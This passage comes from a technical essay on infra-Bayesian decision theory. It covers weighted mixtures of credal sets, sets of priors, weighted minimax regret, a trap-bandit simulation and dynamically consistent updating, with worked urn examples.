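The right-hand side is the value the agent would calculate if it could use its full prior, and the left-hand side is a lower bound it can compute. Suppose the full prior contains three hypotheses about the urn. Under two of them, with weight 1/4 each, the first person filled it and the chance of red is 30% or 50%. Under the third, with weight 1/2, the second person filled it and the chance is 80%. Under the full prior, the bet on red is worth 0.6. If the agent coarsens the first two hypotheses to $[0.2, 0.6]$ and the third to $[0.5, 0.9]$, it gets the earlier pair of equally weighted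 hypotheses and the lower bound of 0.35.

This is the best of Kosoy's replies, but it leaves two gaps. It doesn't determine how coarse the sets should be, and the bound on the bet falls to zero if the agent coarsens every hypothesis to the set of all distributions. The bound also concerns the full prior, which may be wrong. Kosoy expects the truth to lie outside the agent's precise hypotheses and only hopes that one of the credal sets contains it. Suppose the first person filled the urn and the chance of red is 20%. The bet is then worth 0.2, although the agent valued it at 0.35 and turned down a sure 0.32 to take it. A weighted mixture guarantees its value only on average over the hypotheses, so an agent that wants a guarantee under each of them has to give up the weights.

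Kosoy also suggests reading the weights as how much the agent minds doing badly under each hypothesis, rather than as beliefs. On this reading, the agent should mind less about complex hypotheses because they are harder to learn. Some such weighting is hard to avoid when there are many hypotheses. Suppose the agent adds a third hypothesis about the urn, which allows any chance of red from 0 to 1. If this hypothesis has a weight of 0.01 and the rest is split equally between the other two, the bet on red is still worth 0.3465. Without weights, the bet is worth nothing, and the agent would prefer a sure payment of 0.01.

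But a hypothesis that is hard to learn can still be important. If a complex hypothesis describes a rare disaster, an agent that gives it little weight because it is complex will also give little weight to the disaster. On this reading, the agent has to choose weights based on what it wants to protect, with simplicity as only one consideration.

Kosoy also replies that averaging regret over a prior and taking the worst case are both standard in reinforcement learning. This doesn't quite answer Wyeth, who was puzzled by doing both at once. Kosoy adds that nobody has to use a single prior, because an agent can be imprecise about the weights too.

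### From a single prior to no prior

An agent that is imprecise about the weights has a set of priors. This is a set $\Lambda$ of admissible weight vectors $\lambda=(\lambda_1,\dots,\lambda_n)$, each consisting of non-negative numbers that sum to one. The agent values a payoff by the worst of them:

$$\underline{E}_\Lambda(f)=\min_{\lambda\in\Lambda}\;\sum_i\lambda_i\min_{p\in K_i}E_p(f).$$

If $\Lambda$ contains a single vector, this is the weighted mixture. If $\Lambda$ contains every possible vector, the minimum is reached by putting all the weight on whichever hypothesis gives the payoff its lowest value, because an average is never smaller than the smallest number in it. The result is the lower expectation over the unweighted union, which is the convex hull of all the credal sets together.

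In the urn example, if the weight on $H_1$ is $\lambda$, the bet on red is worth $0.2\lambda+0.5(1-\lambda)=0.5-0.3\lambda$. This exceeds the safe act's 0.32 when $\lambda$ is below 0.6.

| Admissible weights on $H_1$ | Bet on red | Bet on black | Range for the chance of red | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 only | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.35 to 0.75 | Bet on red |
| 0.4 to 0.7 | 0.29 | 0.22 | 0.29 to 0.78 | Safe act |
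| 0 to 1 (unweighted union) | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.20 to 0.90 | Safe act |

In the middle row, the worst weight is 0.7 for the bet on red and 0.4 for the bet on black, so no single admissible prior produces both worst cases. Imprecision about the weights also adds to the imprecision within the hypotheses. The range for the chance of red is 0.4 wide with one prior, 0.49 with the set of priors and 0.7 with the union.

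The agreement between the two methods of mixing carries over. Crès and colleagues prove that, for a closed and convex $\Lambda$, the formula gives the lower expectation over the set

$$K_\Lambda=\Big\{\sum_i\lambda_ip_i \;:\; \lambda\in\Lambda,\ p_i\in K_i\text{ for every } i\Big\}.$$

In the game, the opponent now chooses the weights from $\Lambda$ as well as a distribution from each $K_i$. Whatever weights it chooses, it still does best to take the worst distribution from each set.

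They object that the unweighted union ignores how many experts hold each opinion. If nine experts put the probability of an event at 0.4 and one puts it at 0.1, the union is the range from 0.1 to 0.4. The range is the same if nine experts answer 0.1 and one answers 0.4. A set of priors can distinguish the two cases without fixing exact weights. If each expert's weight must lie between 0.05 and 0.15, the range is 0.355 to 0.385 in the first case and 0.115 to 0.145 in the second.

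The same argument is weaker for hypotheses that an agent writes down itself. Ten experts are ten sources of evidence, but an agent can split one hypothesis into nine similar ones without learning anything. Splitting doesn't change the unweighted union, but if the agent limits each hypothesis's weight, it has to change those limits to keep the split from altering its behaviour.

### What the axioms settle

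Crès and colleagues also ask under what conditions a decision maker must use a set of priors. They assume that she and the experts all follow the maximin rule and share one utility function. Their main condition, Expert Uncertainty Aversion, compares an act $f$ with a weighted average of other acts' values. If every expert, using their own valuations, values $f$ at least as highly as that average, then the decision maker must do so too, using hers. They prove that this condition holds exactly when her valuations follow the formula above for some closed and convex set $\Lambda$.

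The condition rules out keeping only the distributions that all the experts allow. In the earlier example, the first expert leans towards state 1 and the second towards state 2. The first values a bet on state 1 at 0.5 and a bet on state 2 at 0, while the second values them at 0 and 0.5. Both experts therefore value the two bets at 0.25 on average, no more than a sure payment of 0.25. But a decision maker who keeps only the distribution they share, which gives each state probability 0.5, values each bet at 0.5. Her average is 0.5, which is more than the sure payment, so she breaks the condition.

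A weaker condition is enough if the decision maker wants a rule that works for any experts she might consult. *Unanimity and the aggregation of multiple prior opinions* (2018) considers rules under which her value for an act depends only on the experts' values for that act. It shows that using a set of weights is the only such rule that always respects unanimity, meaning that she prefers one act to another whenever all the experts do.

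These theorems show that an agent which accepts the axioms must have some $\Lambda$, but the agent can decide how large $\Lambda$ should be. A single weight vector satisfies the axioms, and so do the set of all weight vectors and everything in between. The theorems therefore don't settle whether to have weights or none.

The assumption of a shared utility function is essential. Gajdos, Tallon and Vergnaud (2007), in *Representation and aggregation of preferences under uncertainty*, show that a society can't combine the preferences of maximin agents with sufficiently different tastes into a maximin preference, even if the agents all have the same credal set, unless it follows a single agent or the agents all have precise beliefs. In their example, two agents know nothing about which of two states will occur. Agent 1 gets a utility of 1 from outcome $y$ and 0 from $x$, and agent 2 gets 0 from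 $y$ and 1 from $x$. An act that yields $x$ in one state and $y$ in the other has a worst case of 0 for both agents, so any weighted sum of their values is 0.

If society gives agent 1 a weight of $\lambda$, it values getting $y$ for certain at $\lambda$ and getting $x$ for certain at $1-\lambda$. If society also follows the maximin rule, the act must be worth at least the smaller of these two numbers, which is above 0 unless one agent has all the weight. This contradicts the earlier calculation. The problem doesn't arise for one agent with several hypotheses about the world, because the agent applies the same utility function under all of them. It would arise if the hypotheses also disagreed about what is valuable.

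### Information and caution

When an agent allows weights from 0.4 to 0.7, an observer can't tell whether the agent's evidence supports exactly this range or whether the agent has better evidence and is being cautious. Crès and colleagues accept that $\Lambda$ can reflect both evidence and caution, and *Unanimity and the aggregation of multiple prior opinions* treats the maximin model's failure to separate belief from attitude as a limitation.

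Gajdos, Hayashi and colleagues (2008), in *Attitude toward imprecise information*, separate the two by making the information part of the problem. The decision maker learns that the true distribution lies in a set $P$, and then applies the maximin rule to a set selected from within $P$. One decision maker is more averse to imprecision than another exactly when her selected set contains the other's. Under further axioms, she values a payoff at

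$$\varepsilon\min_{p\in P}E_p(f)+(1-\varepsilon)E_{s(P)}(f),$$

where $s(P)$ is a central member of $P$ called its Steiner point, and $\varepsilon$ between 0 and 1 measures her aversion. For a range of chances, the Steiner point is the midpoint.

If the agent's information about the urn is the unweighted union, from 0.2 to 0.9, the midpoint is 0.55 and the bet on red is worth $0.55-0.35\varepsilon$. The agent prefers the bet to the safe act if $\varepsilon$ is below about 0.66. So an agent without prior weights on the hypotheses doesn't have to be as pessimistic as the union makes it. But it avoids that pessimism by giving weight $1-\varepsilon$ to a single distribution, which it picks only because it is in the middle. In the example with nine experts on one side and one on the other, the midpoint is 0.25 whichever side has the nine.

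An agent might also have different attitudes to imprecision within a source and conflict between sources. Gajdos and Vergnaud (2009), in *Decisions with conflicting and imprecise information*, argue that the usual procedure of pooling the experts' information before deciding cannot account for both attitudes. When the decision maker treats two experts alike, Gajdos and Vergnaud's rule uses a range of weights centred on one half. In the urn example, a range from $0.5-\delta$ to $0.5+\delta$ makes the bet on red worth $0.35-0.3\delta$, so the agent takes it if $\delta$ is below 0.1. Separating the two attitudes partly defends the combination that puzzled Wyeth, because an agent can be fully cautious about the contents of the urn and only slightly cautious, or not cautious at all, about who filled it.

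### Weighting distributions and minimizing regret

An agent that uses a set of priors still has to choose the set's limits, and if it can't justify a weight of exactly 0.5, it may find it no easier to justify limits of 0.4 and 0.7. Halpern and Leung (2013), in *Weighted Sets of Probabilities and Minimax Weighted Expected Regret*, make a similar complaint about sets of distributions in general, since a distribution just inside the limits counts fully and one just outside doesn't count at all. They propose giving each distribution a weight between 0 and 1, with the highest weight equal to 1. The weights don't have to sum to 1, so the agent can give a weight of 1 to every chance of heads from 1/3 to 2/3, whereas a uniform probability over that range would give each chance a probability of zero.

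For each distribution, the agent multiplies an action's expected regret by the distribution's weight. It then chooses the action whose largest weighted regret is smallest, rather than averaging across distributions. This rule is the same as ordinary minimax regret if every weight is 1, and the same as maximizing expected utility if there is only one distribution. Halpern and Leung also give axioms that characterize the rule.

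The rule uses regret because a hypothesis with a small weight should be less of a concern, and multiplying its regret by that weight makes the regret smaller. If the rule weighted positive payoffs instead, a small weight would bring the payoff closer to zero and make a barely credible hypothesis look like the worst case.

In their example, a robot carrying 1,000 cupcakes falls down a flight of stairs. If the stairs are ten feet high, one cupcake breaks, which the client will tolerate. If they are fifteen feet high, ten break, which the client won't tolerate.

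| Action | Payoff, one broken | Payoff, ten broken | Regret, one broken | Regret, ten broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continue | 10,000 | −10,000 | 0 | 10,000 |
| Go back for new cupcakes | 0 | 0 | 10,000 | 0 |
| Check, then decide | 5,001 | −4,999 | 4,999 | 4,999 |

Under the maximin rule without weights, the robot goes back. Under Halpern and Leung's rule, with a weight of 1 on both heights, it checks. It continues without checking only if the weight on fifteen feet drops below 0.4999 while the weight on ten feet stays at 1. A Bayesian robot would check only if its probability for ten feet were between 0.4999 and 0.5001.

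For the bet on red, using regret matters more than the choice of weights. Suppose every distribution in a hypothesis gets the same weight. Under $H_1$, the bet's maximum regret is 0.12, as before, while the safe act's regret reaches 0.28 when the chance of red is 0.6. Reducing the weight on $H_1$ reduces both figures in proportion, so the agent takes the bet whatever the weights are. If an agent rejects the bet under the unweighted union, it therefore does so because of the maximin rule as well as the absence of weights.

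### A slot machine with a trap

Aryal and colleagues compare agents with and without weights in simulation. Their trap bandit has two arms, as on a slot machine. One arm gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, and the agent doesn't know which is which. The world is either safe or risky. In a risky world, the arm that gives rewards more often also has a small chance of losing the agent 1,000. The regret figures imply that this chance is 1% per pull and that each run lasts 100 pulls.

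The Bayesian agents assign a prior probability to the world being risky, whereas the infra-Bayesian agent takes the unweighted union of the safe and risky worlds. Both kinds of agent give equal weight to the two ways of assigning the payout rates to the arms. The infra-Bayesian agent therefore averages over the two assignments within each kind of world, then takes the worst case across the two kinds, which is the reverse of the order that Wyeth questioned. This is also equivalent to using a set of priors, $\Lambda$, over four precise hypotheses. $\Lambda$ contains every way of dividing the weight between safe and risky that keeps the two assignments equally likely.

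The table gives results for agents that always take the action they currently value most. Regret is relative to an agent that knows the true world.

| Probability that the world is risky | Agent | Agent's prior probability of a risky world | Catastrophe rate | Median regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | Infra-Bayesian | None | 0.040 | 9.60 |
| 0.99 | Bayesian | 0.99 | 0.040 | 9.60 |
| 0.99 | Bayesian | 0.01 | 0.650 | 609.60 |
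| 0.01 | Infra-Bayesian | None | 0.000 | 39.60 |
| 0.01 | Bayesian | 0.01 | 0.015 | 0.40 |

When most worlds are risky, the Bayesian with the wrong prior keeps pulling the trapped arm. Thompson sampling, in which the agent randomly draws a hypothesis according to its current probabilities and acts as if it were true, hardly helps; its catastrophe rate is 0.645. The infra-Bayesian agent avoids this mistake without knowing how common risky worlds are, but a Bayesian with the right prior does exactly as well.

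When most worlds are safe, the infra-Bayesian agent's caution gives it more regret than the Bayesian. Each pull of the worse arm in a safe world adds 0.4 to regret, so the infra-Bayesian's median regret of 39.60 corresponds to choosing that arm 99 times out of 100, and the Bayesian's median of 0.40 to choosing it once. Counting the rare disasters that a median leaves out doesn't reverse the comparison. Even if the Bayesian pulled the trapped arm 100 times in every risky world, it would lose 960 in 1% of worlds, which adds only 9.6 to its average regret.

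The wrong prior in this experiment is also extreme. If an agent knows which arm gives a reward more often and assigns probability $\alpha$ to the world being risky, a pull of that arm is worth about $0.7-10\alpha$ and a pull of the other is worth 0.3. A Bayesian therefore avoids the trap if $\alpha$ is above 0.04. When 99% of worlds are risky, a prior of 0.5 would be badly wrong, but it would lead to the same cautious choice as the correct prior.

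This small workshop study has two arms, a handful of hypotheses and a trap designed to penalize misplaced confidence, so it can't establish how often real agents would benefit from dropping their weights. In this problem, though, an agent whose set of priors included any probability of a risky world above 4% would avoid the higher-reward arm, just as the union does. It could avoid losing reward in safe worlds only if it had grounds to rule those probabilities out.

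## What happens to the weights when evidence arrives?

A Bayesian agent uses Bayes' rule to update its prior weights, multiplying each hypothesis's weight by the probability that hypothesis gave the evidence, then rescaling the weights to sum to one. When a hypothesis is a credal set, it usually gives the evidence a range of probabilities, so there is no single number to multiply by.

Suppose again that one of two people filled an urn and that the agent gives each of them a weight of one half. If the first person filled it ($H_1$), the chance of red is now somewhere in $[0.1, 0.9]$. If the second did ($H_2$), it is exactly 0.5. Someone draws a ball, and it is red. If the chance of red under $H_1$ was $p$, the posterior weight of $H_1$ is

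$$\frac{0.5\,p}{0.5\,p+0.5\times 0.5}=\frac{p}{p+0.5}.$$

This is 1/6 when $p$ is 0.1 and 9/14 when $p$ is 0.9, or about 0.17 and 0.64. Depending on $p$, the red ball is either strong evidence against $H_1$ or modest evidence for it, and $H_1$ does not specify $p$. Putting the ball back and drawing a second red one widens the range to between 1/26 and 81/106.

### Updating every distribution separately

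One response is to accept the range by using full Bayesian updating, which applies Bayes' rule to each distribution in the credal set separately and keeps all the results. The weighted mixture of $H_1$ and $H_2$ contains one distribution for each value of $p$, so the single prior weight of 0.5 becomes a set of posterior weights from 1/6 to 9/14.

Pires (2002), in *A Rule for Updating Ambiguous Beliefs*, derives this rule from axioms about a maximin agent's preferences. One axiom links the agent's preferences before and after the evidence. Suppose that after the evidence the agent would be indifferent between an uncertain payoff $f$ and a sure amount $y$. Then beforehand it should be indifferent between $y$ for certain and a deal that pays $f$ if the evidence occurs and $y$ if it doesn't. Given her other axioms, and provided every distribution gives the evidence a positive probability, only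 full Bayesian updating satisfies this axiom. Pires grants that the rule may look extreme, because it keeps distributions under which the evidence was very unlikely. She argues that a cautious agent shouldn't discard a distribution until it is sure that the distribution is wrong.

A problem arises when the agent plans ahead. Suppose that after seeing the ball it can choose either a ticket that pays 1 if the first person filled the urn, or 0.4 in cash. Before the draw, a plan to take the ticket for either colour is worth 0.5, because $H_1$ has a weight of one half whatever $p$ is. A plan to take the cash for either colour is worth 0.4, and a plan to take the ticket after one colour and the cash after the other is worth 0.33. So the agent plans to take the ticket for either colour.

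Then the ball turns out to be red. The ticket's lower expectation is now 1/6, so the agent takes the cash. The agent would also have taken the cash if the ball had been black, because the chance of black also lies in $[0.1, 0.9]$ under $H_1$ and is 0.5 under $H_2$. The agent can therefore foresee that it will abandon its plan whichever color the ball is, and it would pay almost 0.1 not to look.

Statisticians call this spreading of probabilities dilation. In *Making Decisions Using Sets of Probabilities*, Grünwald and Halpern (2014) use a starker example from the statistician Peter Walley, in which someone tosses a fair coin twice and the second toss may depend on the first in any way. The chance of heads on the second toss is one half beforehand, but after either result of the first toss it could be anything from 0 to 1.

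Grünwald and Halpern explain the broken plans with two games against a bookie who picks the distribution. In the first, the bookie picks before the ball is drawn, so the same $p$ applies to both colours. A low $p$ hurts the ticket holder if the ball is red but helps if it is black. In the second, the bookie sees the ball before picking and can choose 0.1 after red and 0.9 after black. The agent planned for the first game but, by updating every distribution separately, acted as if it were playing the second. With only one distribution, the bookie has no choice to make and the two games are the same, so a Bayesian doesn't have this problem. Full Bayesian updating is correct for the second game, so an agent has to decide which bookie it is guarding against.

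It also preserves the plan if the credal set is rectangular, a condition due to the economists Larry Epstein and Martin Schneider, and every distribution in the set gives every possible observation a positive probability. A rectangular set contains every distribution that combines one member's probabilities for the evidence with any member's prediction after each observation, so the predictions after red and after black can come from different members. The urn's credal set isn't rectangular. Enlarging it to make it rectangular would add a distribution that gives $H_1$ a probability of 1/6 after red and 1/6 after black, and so 1/6 overall. The ticket would then be worth 1/6 from the start, and the agent would plan to take the cash and follow that plan. The agent would be consistent, but it would no longer have its prior weight of one half.

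### Remembering the outcomes that did not happen

Dynamic consistency requires that a plan that is best before the evidence arrives is still best afterwards. Hanany and Klibanoff (2007), in *Updating preferences with multiple priors*, use a narrow version in which the agent, when the evidence arrives, compares its plan only with alternatives that would have given the same results if the evidence had not occurred. The infra-Bayesian update meets this requirement without enlarging the credal set. For each distribution, the agent records the value it would have received in the outcomes that the evidence has ruled out.

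The record is the constant offset $b$ in the infra-Bayesian value $\lambda E_\mu(f)+b$ introduced earlier. Kosoy and Appel call the pair $(\lambda\mu, b)$ an a-measure, short for affine measure; an ordinary distribution has $\lambda=1$ and $b=0$. The agent also needs an off-event utility $g$, which specifies what it counts as its payoff in each ruled-out outcome. If all payoffs lie between 0 and 1, the update on an event $L$ has three steps:

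1. Cut each distribution down to the outcomes in $L$, without rescaling it. A distribution that gave $L$ a low probability now has little mass left.
2. Add to each constant $b$ the value that the a-measure gave to the outcomes outside $L$, counted with $g$.
3. Renormalize the whole set. Subtract the same number from every constant and divide everything by another number, so that a payoff of 0 on $L$ has a lower expectation of 0 and a payoff of 1 has a lower expectation of 1.

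The table shows these steps applied to the two ends of $H_1$ after a red ball, first with $g=0$ for every black outcome and then with $g=1$. Each pair gives the mass left on red, followed by the constant.

| Chance of red | $g=0$, after step 2 | $g=0$, renormalized | $g=1$, after step 2 | $g=1$, renormalized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | (0.1, 0) | (1, 0) | (0.1, 0.9) | (1/9, 8/9) |
| 0.9 | (0.9, 0) | (9, 0) | (0.9, 0.1) | (1, 0) |

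A mass of 9 is not a probability, but this causes no problem. A payoff of 0.5 is worth 4.5 under the member with that mass and 0.5 under the other, so the minimum is 0.5. With $g=0$, the worst case after a red ball therefore comes from the member that made red least likely. With $g=1$, it comes from the member that made red most likely, because the other member's value now includes a large constant.

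The constants matter even if every distribution gave the evidence the same probability. Suppose an agent sees a fair coin land, says "heads" or "tails", and is in one of two environments to which it assigns no weights. The first pays 1 for naming the side that came up and 0 otherwise. The second pays 0.5 if the coin lands tails, whatever the agent says; if it lands heads, "tails" earns 1 and "heads" earns 0. Among plans that don't randomize, always saying "tails" has the highest guaranteed expected payoff, 0.5. If the coin lands heads, the result doesn't help distinguish the environments, because both gave it a probability of one half. Under full Bayesian updating, each answer then has a worst case of 0. But the tails branch had contributed 0.5 to the plan's expected payoff in the first environment and 0.25 in the second. With these constants added back, "tails" guarantees 0.5 and "heads"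 only 0.25, so the agent still says "tails", as planned.

Write $(f;g)$ for the payoff that equals $f$ on $L$ and $g$ off it. The three steps then amount to one formula for the value of $f$ after the update:

$$\underline{E}(f\mid L,g)=\frac{\underline{E}(f;g)-\underline{E}(0;g)}{\underline{E}(1;g)-\underline{E}(0;g)}.$$

For a single distribution, the part of the expected value that comes from $g$ is the same in every term and cancels. This leaves the expected value of $f$ on $L$ divided by the probability of $L$, which is Bayes' rule, so a Bayesian can ignore the payoffs of ruled-out outcomes. For a credal set, different payoffs can have different worst distributions, so $g$ doesn't cancel.

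The idea of fixing a payoff for outcomes that the evidence rules out predates infra-Bayesianism. Gilboa and Schmeidler used it in *Updating Ambiguous Beliefs* (1991) to define a family of update rules. As Pires summarizes their argument, a pessimist should fix the best possible prize, as if everything would have gone well had this evidence not turned up. For preferences that can be represented both by a credal set and by a non-additive probability (one whose values for separate events needn't add up), this rule is equivalent to keeping only the distributions that gave the evidence its highest probability and applying Bayes' rule to those.

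A-measures let an agent keep updating this way as more evidence arrives. With a fixed $g$, updating on one event and then another gives the same result as updating on both at once. Aryal and colleagues take $g$ to be the function that scores the agent's whole history. They note that the first two steps are linear, so they add no corners to the list the program stores.

### The update theorem for mixtures

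Kosoy and Appel's theorem says what this update does to a prior over imprecise hypotheses. The updated mixture is a weighted mixture of the separately updated hypotheses, with new weights

$$w_i'=\frac{w_iP_i}{\sum_j w_jP_j},\qquad P_i=\underline{E}_i(1;g)-\underline{E}_i(0;g).$$

The rule for updating the weights has the form of Bayes' rule, with $P_i$ in place of the probability of the evidence. The proof uses the fact that the mixture's lower expectation is the weighted average of the hypotheses' lower expectations. The numerator of the update formula is therefore $\sum_i w_i[\underline{E}_i(f;g)-\underline{E}_i(0;g)]$, and each bracket equals $P_i$ times the updated value of $f$ under hypothesis $i$. The denominator is $\sum_i w_iP_i$, and dividing gives the theorem.

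For the red ball, suppose $g$ is a constant $c$. Under $H_1$, a payoff of 1 on red and $c$ on black has its lowest expected value, $0.1+0.9c$, when red is rare. A payoff of 0 on red and $c$ on black has its lowest expected value, $0.1c$, when red is common. The difference is $P_1=0.1+0.8c$. $H_2$ has only one distribution, and $P_2$ is 0.5 whatever $c$ is.

| Off-event utility | $P_1$ | $P_2$ | New weight of $H_1$ |
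|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1/6 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1/2 |
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 9/14 |

The two extreme choices of $g$ give the two ends of the original range. No other choice of $g$ leads outside that range, even one that varies from outcome to outcome. Under the distribution that is worst for $(1;g)$, the expected value of $(1;g)$ exceeds that of $(0;g)$ by exactly that distribution's probability of the evidence. The expected value of $(0;g)$ under this distribution is at least its worst-case value, so $P_i$ is at least the lowest probability that the hypothesis gives the evidence. The same argument with the distribution that is worst for $(0;g)$ shows that $P_i$ is at most the highest. The off-event utility therefore determines a single posterior weight within the range that Bayes' rule left open.

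In the ticket example, the agent planned to take the ticket after a black ball too, so $g$ is 1 if the first person filled the urn and 0 if the second did. Then $P_1$ is 0.9 and $P_2$ is 0.5. The new weight of $H_1$ is 9/14, the ticket is worth 9/14, and the agent takes it as planned.

By symmetry, the weight of $H_1$ would also have risen to 9/14 after a black ball. A Bayesian's weight for a hypothesis cannot rise whichever ball is drawn, because the possible posterior weights must average out to the prior weight. The new weights here are a tool for choosing actions, not the agent's opinion about who filled the urn.

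Updating by the theorem only shifts weight between hypotheses, so the agent can't learn a pattern that none of them describes. In another of Aryal and colleagues' bandits, an unknown mechanism chooses new reward probabilities before every pull, between 0.3 and 0.7 for the first arm and between 0.4 and 0.8 for the second. Their infra-Bayesian agent always pulls the second arm, which guarantees an average of at least 0.4, and it doesn't switch even if the first arm keeps paying more. That is right for an agent whose only hypothesis is that past rewards don't help predict the next one. To profit from a lucky streak, the agent would need a second hypothesis under which streaks last.

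### Hypotheses under which no choice matters

$P_i$ is how much the worst-case value under hypothesis $i$ rises when the payoff on $L$ changes from the worst possible to the best possible. If the value stays the same, $P_i$ is zero and the hypothesis drops out of the mixture, however much weight it had before.

Suppose the agent again adds the hypothesis that allows any chance of red. With $g=0$, this hypothesis disappears after one red ball, even though it is compatible with every outcome. The hypothesis allows a zero chance of red, so any plan that pays only after red had a guaranteed value of zero under it. It therefore added zero to the value of every such plan, and removing it doesn't change how those plans compare. With $g=1$, the same hypothesis has a $P_i$ of 1, more than either of the others, because the worst case is now that red was certain and the payoff depends entirely on what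 the agent does next.

A hypothesis can also lose its influence while keeping its weight. Suppose a hypothesis with a weight of 0.05 describes a disaster in which every action has a value of zero. It then adds nothing to the overall value of any action, so only the other hypotheses affect which action is best.

If the disaster leaves small differences in value between actions, those differences count in proportion to their size and to the disaster's weight. Suppose working is worth 0.6 in normal times and 0.01 before the disaster, while saying goodbye to friends is worth 0.5 and 0.02. If the disaster has a weight of 0.05, working is worth about 0.57 overall and saying goodbye about 0.48, so the agent works. Under the unweighted union, it would spend its time on goodbyes.

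This helps an agent with a broad prior, which will always include some hopeless hypotheses. But it can mislead anyone who wants to know what the agent expects, since a hypothesis may have dropped out only because the agent could do nothing about it.

### Beliefs that depend on payoffs

In Bayesian decision theory, an agent can update its beliefs without consulting its preferences. It can't do this with the infra-Bayesian update, because the new weights depend partly on $g$, which reflects the agent's utilities. Two agents with the same hypotheses, prior and evidence can therefore end up with different weights if they stood to gain different amounts from an outcome that didn't occur. An agent that asks an expert for updated weights also has to explain what it stood to gain from that outcome.

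Hanany and Klibanoff's adaptation of Ellsberg's one-urn problem shows how strange this is and why it is hard to avoid. Their urn holds 120 balls, 40 black and the rest red or yellow. In the credal set, the probability of red ranges from 1/4 to 5/12. The agent will learn whether the drawn ball is yellow and, if it isn't, can bet 1 on black or red. In one version, a yellow ball pays nothing, and in the other it pays 1 whichever bet the agent had planned.

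| | Yellow pays 0: black | Yellow pays 0: red | Yellow pays 1: black | Yellow pays 1: red |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value of the plan in advance | 1/3 | 1/4 | 7/12 | 2/3 |
| After "not yellow", updating every distribution | 4/9 | 3/7 | 4/9 | 3/7 |
| After "not yellow", infra-Bayesian update | 4/7 | 3/7 | 4/9 | 5/9 |

Before the evidence arrives, the agent prefers black in the first version and red in the second, which is Ellsberg's pattern. Under full Bayesian updating, it then prefers black in both versions, contrary to its plan for the second. The infra-Bayesian values, given by the formula with $g=0$ and $g=1$, favor the planned choice in both versions.

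Once the agent knows that the ball isn't yellow, the two versions offer the same bets on the same remaining balls. An agent that considers only what is still possible must therefore make the same choice in both, and so break one of its two plans. This means an agent can't have Ellsberg's preferences, ignore outcomes that can no longer happen, and keep to its plans all at once.

Hanany and Klibanoff also give up the second of these, but their update works differently. Their agent discards some of the distributions and applies Bayes' rule to the rest, so its beliefs remain a set of ordinary probabilities. Which distributions it discards depends on the options and on the plan. These two problems don't require that dependence, since a single posterior, with black and red equally likely, would preserve both plans. The dependence becomes unavoidable when Hanany and Klibanoff add a third option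 that pays 19/36 on black or red and the same as the others on yellow. This option doesn't change the best plan in either version, but to stick to its plans the agent must now give black a probability of at least 19/36 in the first version and at most 17/36 in the second, and no posterior does both. (The infra-Bayesian update also preserves both plans here, because under it the new option is worth 19/36, less than the 4/7 and 5/9 of the planned bets.) The dependence needn't make updating impractical. Hanany, Klibanoff and Marom (2011), in *Dynamically Consistent Updating of Multiple Prior Beliefs*, provide algorithms for rules of this kind that they describe as easy to implement.

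The best reply to the complaint about utilities is that the dependence is what preserves the plan. Rearranging the update formula gives

$$\underline{E}(f;g)=\underline{E}(0;g)+P\,\underline{E}(f\mid L,g),\qquad P=\underline{E}(1;g)-\underline{E}(0;g).$$

The left side is the value, before the evidence arrives, of a plan that yields $f$ on $L$ and $g$ elsewhere. The first term on the right and the factor $P$ are the same for every $f$, so if $P$ is positive, the update preserves the original ranking. In the ticket example, the first term is 0.05 and $P$ is 0.7. Before the draw, the plan to take the ticket is worth $0.05+0.7\times 9/14=0.5$, and the plan to switch to the cash is worth $0.05+0.7\times 0.4=0.33$.

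Hanany and Klibanoff trace a more general form of this reply to the economist Mark Machina. For an agent with Ellsberg's preferences, how good a bet on red is already depends on what yellow pays, even before anyone draws a ball. The update doesn't introduce this dependence, and an agent that dropped it on hearing "not yellow" would be changing its preferences. This seems right, so someone who finds it absurd to care about a yellow ball that never came up has a reason to doubt the maximin rule rather than the update.

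The reply holds only if $g$ is what the agent's plan would have yielded. If the agent in the second version of the urn problem updates with $g=0$, it values black at 4/7 and red at 3/7 and breaks its plan. So the agent has to remember, or be able to reconstruct, what it would have done in circumstances that never arose.

The reply also holds only if the earlier plan is still worth keeping. An agent that has since thought of a hypothesis it had overlooked has good reason to depart from that plan. And if something in the world responds to the evidence before the agent acts, as the bookie does in Grünwald and Halpern's second game, the plan was made for the wrong problem, and the agent does better to update every distribution and choose again.

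## Can a small change in the prior change the best action?

An agent that updates correctly still depends on its prior weights. It can seldom justify giving a hypothesis a weight of 0.59 rather than 0.61, yet a difference that small can change which action is best. On average the change makes little difference, because the actions have almost equal expected value near the point where the best one switches. But it can lead to a much worse outcome if an unlikely hypothesis turns out to be true.

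### What moves when the weights move

In the original urn example, the chance of red lies in $[0.2, 0.6]$ under $H_1$ and in $[0.5, 0.9]$ under $H_2$, and a safe act pays 0.32. If $H_1$ has weight $\lambda$, the bet on red is worth $0.5-0.3\lambda$.

| Weight on $H_1$ | Bet on red | Safe act | Best value | Best action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.350 | 0.320 | 0.350 | Bet on red |
| 0.59 | 0.323 | 0.320 | 0.323 | Bet on red |
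| 0.60 | 0.320 | 0.320 | 0.320 | Either |
| 0.61 | 0.317 | 0.320 | 0.320 | Safe act |
| 0.70 | 0.290 | 0.320 | 0.320 | Safe act |

The value of the bet falls linearly as $\lambda$ grows. The best attainable value falls with it to 0.32 and then stays constant. It is therefore continuous, with a kink at $\lambda = 0.6$, where the best action changes abruptly.

The same happens in general. Write $v_i(\pi)$ for the lower expectation of policy $\pi$ under hypothesis $i$. The mixture gives the policy the value

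$$V_w(\pi)=\sum_i w_i\,v_i(\pi).$$

The value of a fixed policy $\pi$ is linear in the weights, because the credal sets, and therefore the numbers $v_i(\pi)$, don't depend on the weights. *Self-Optimizing and Pareto-Optimal Policies in General Environments based on Bayes-Mixtures* proves this linearity for precise hypotheses. The same argument works for imprecise ones, because each minimum is taken inside a single hypothesis.

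The best value, $V^*_w=\max_\pi V_w(\pi)$, is convex in $w$ because it is a maximum of linear functions. The best value under an average of two priors is therefore at most the average of the two best values. This is why the best policy in the Newcomb mixture was worth 6.5, while the best policies for the two hypotheses averaged 6.75.

### How much the wrong weights can cost

To say how small a change in the prior is, we need a distance between priors. The total variation distance between $w$ and $w'$ is

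$$\delta=\tfrac12\sum_i|w_i-w'_i|.$$

This is also the largest difference between the probabilities the two priors assign to any set of hypotheses. With only two hypotheses, it is the change in the weight of either one.

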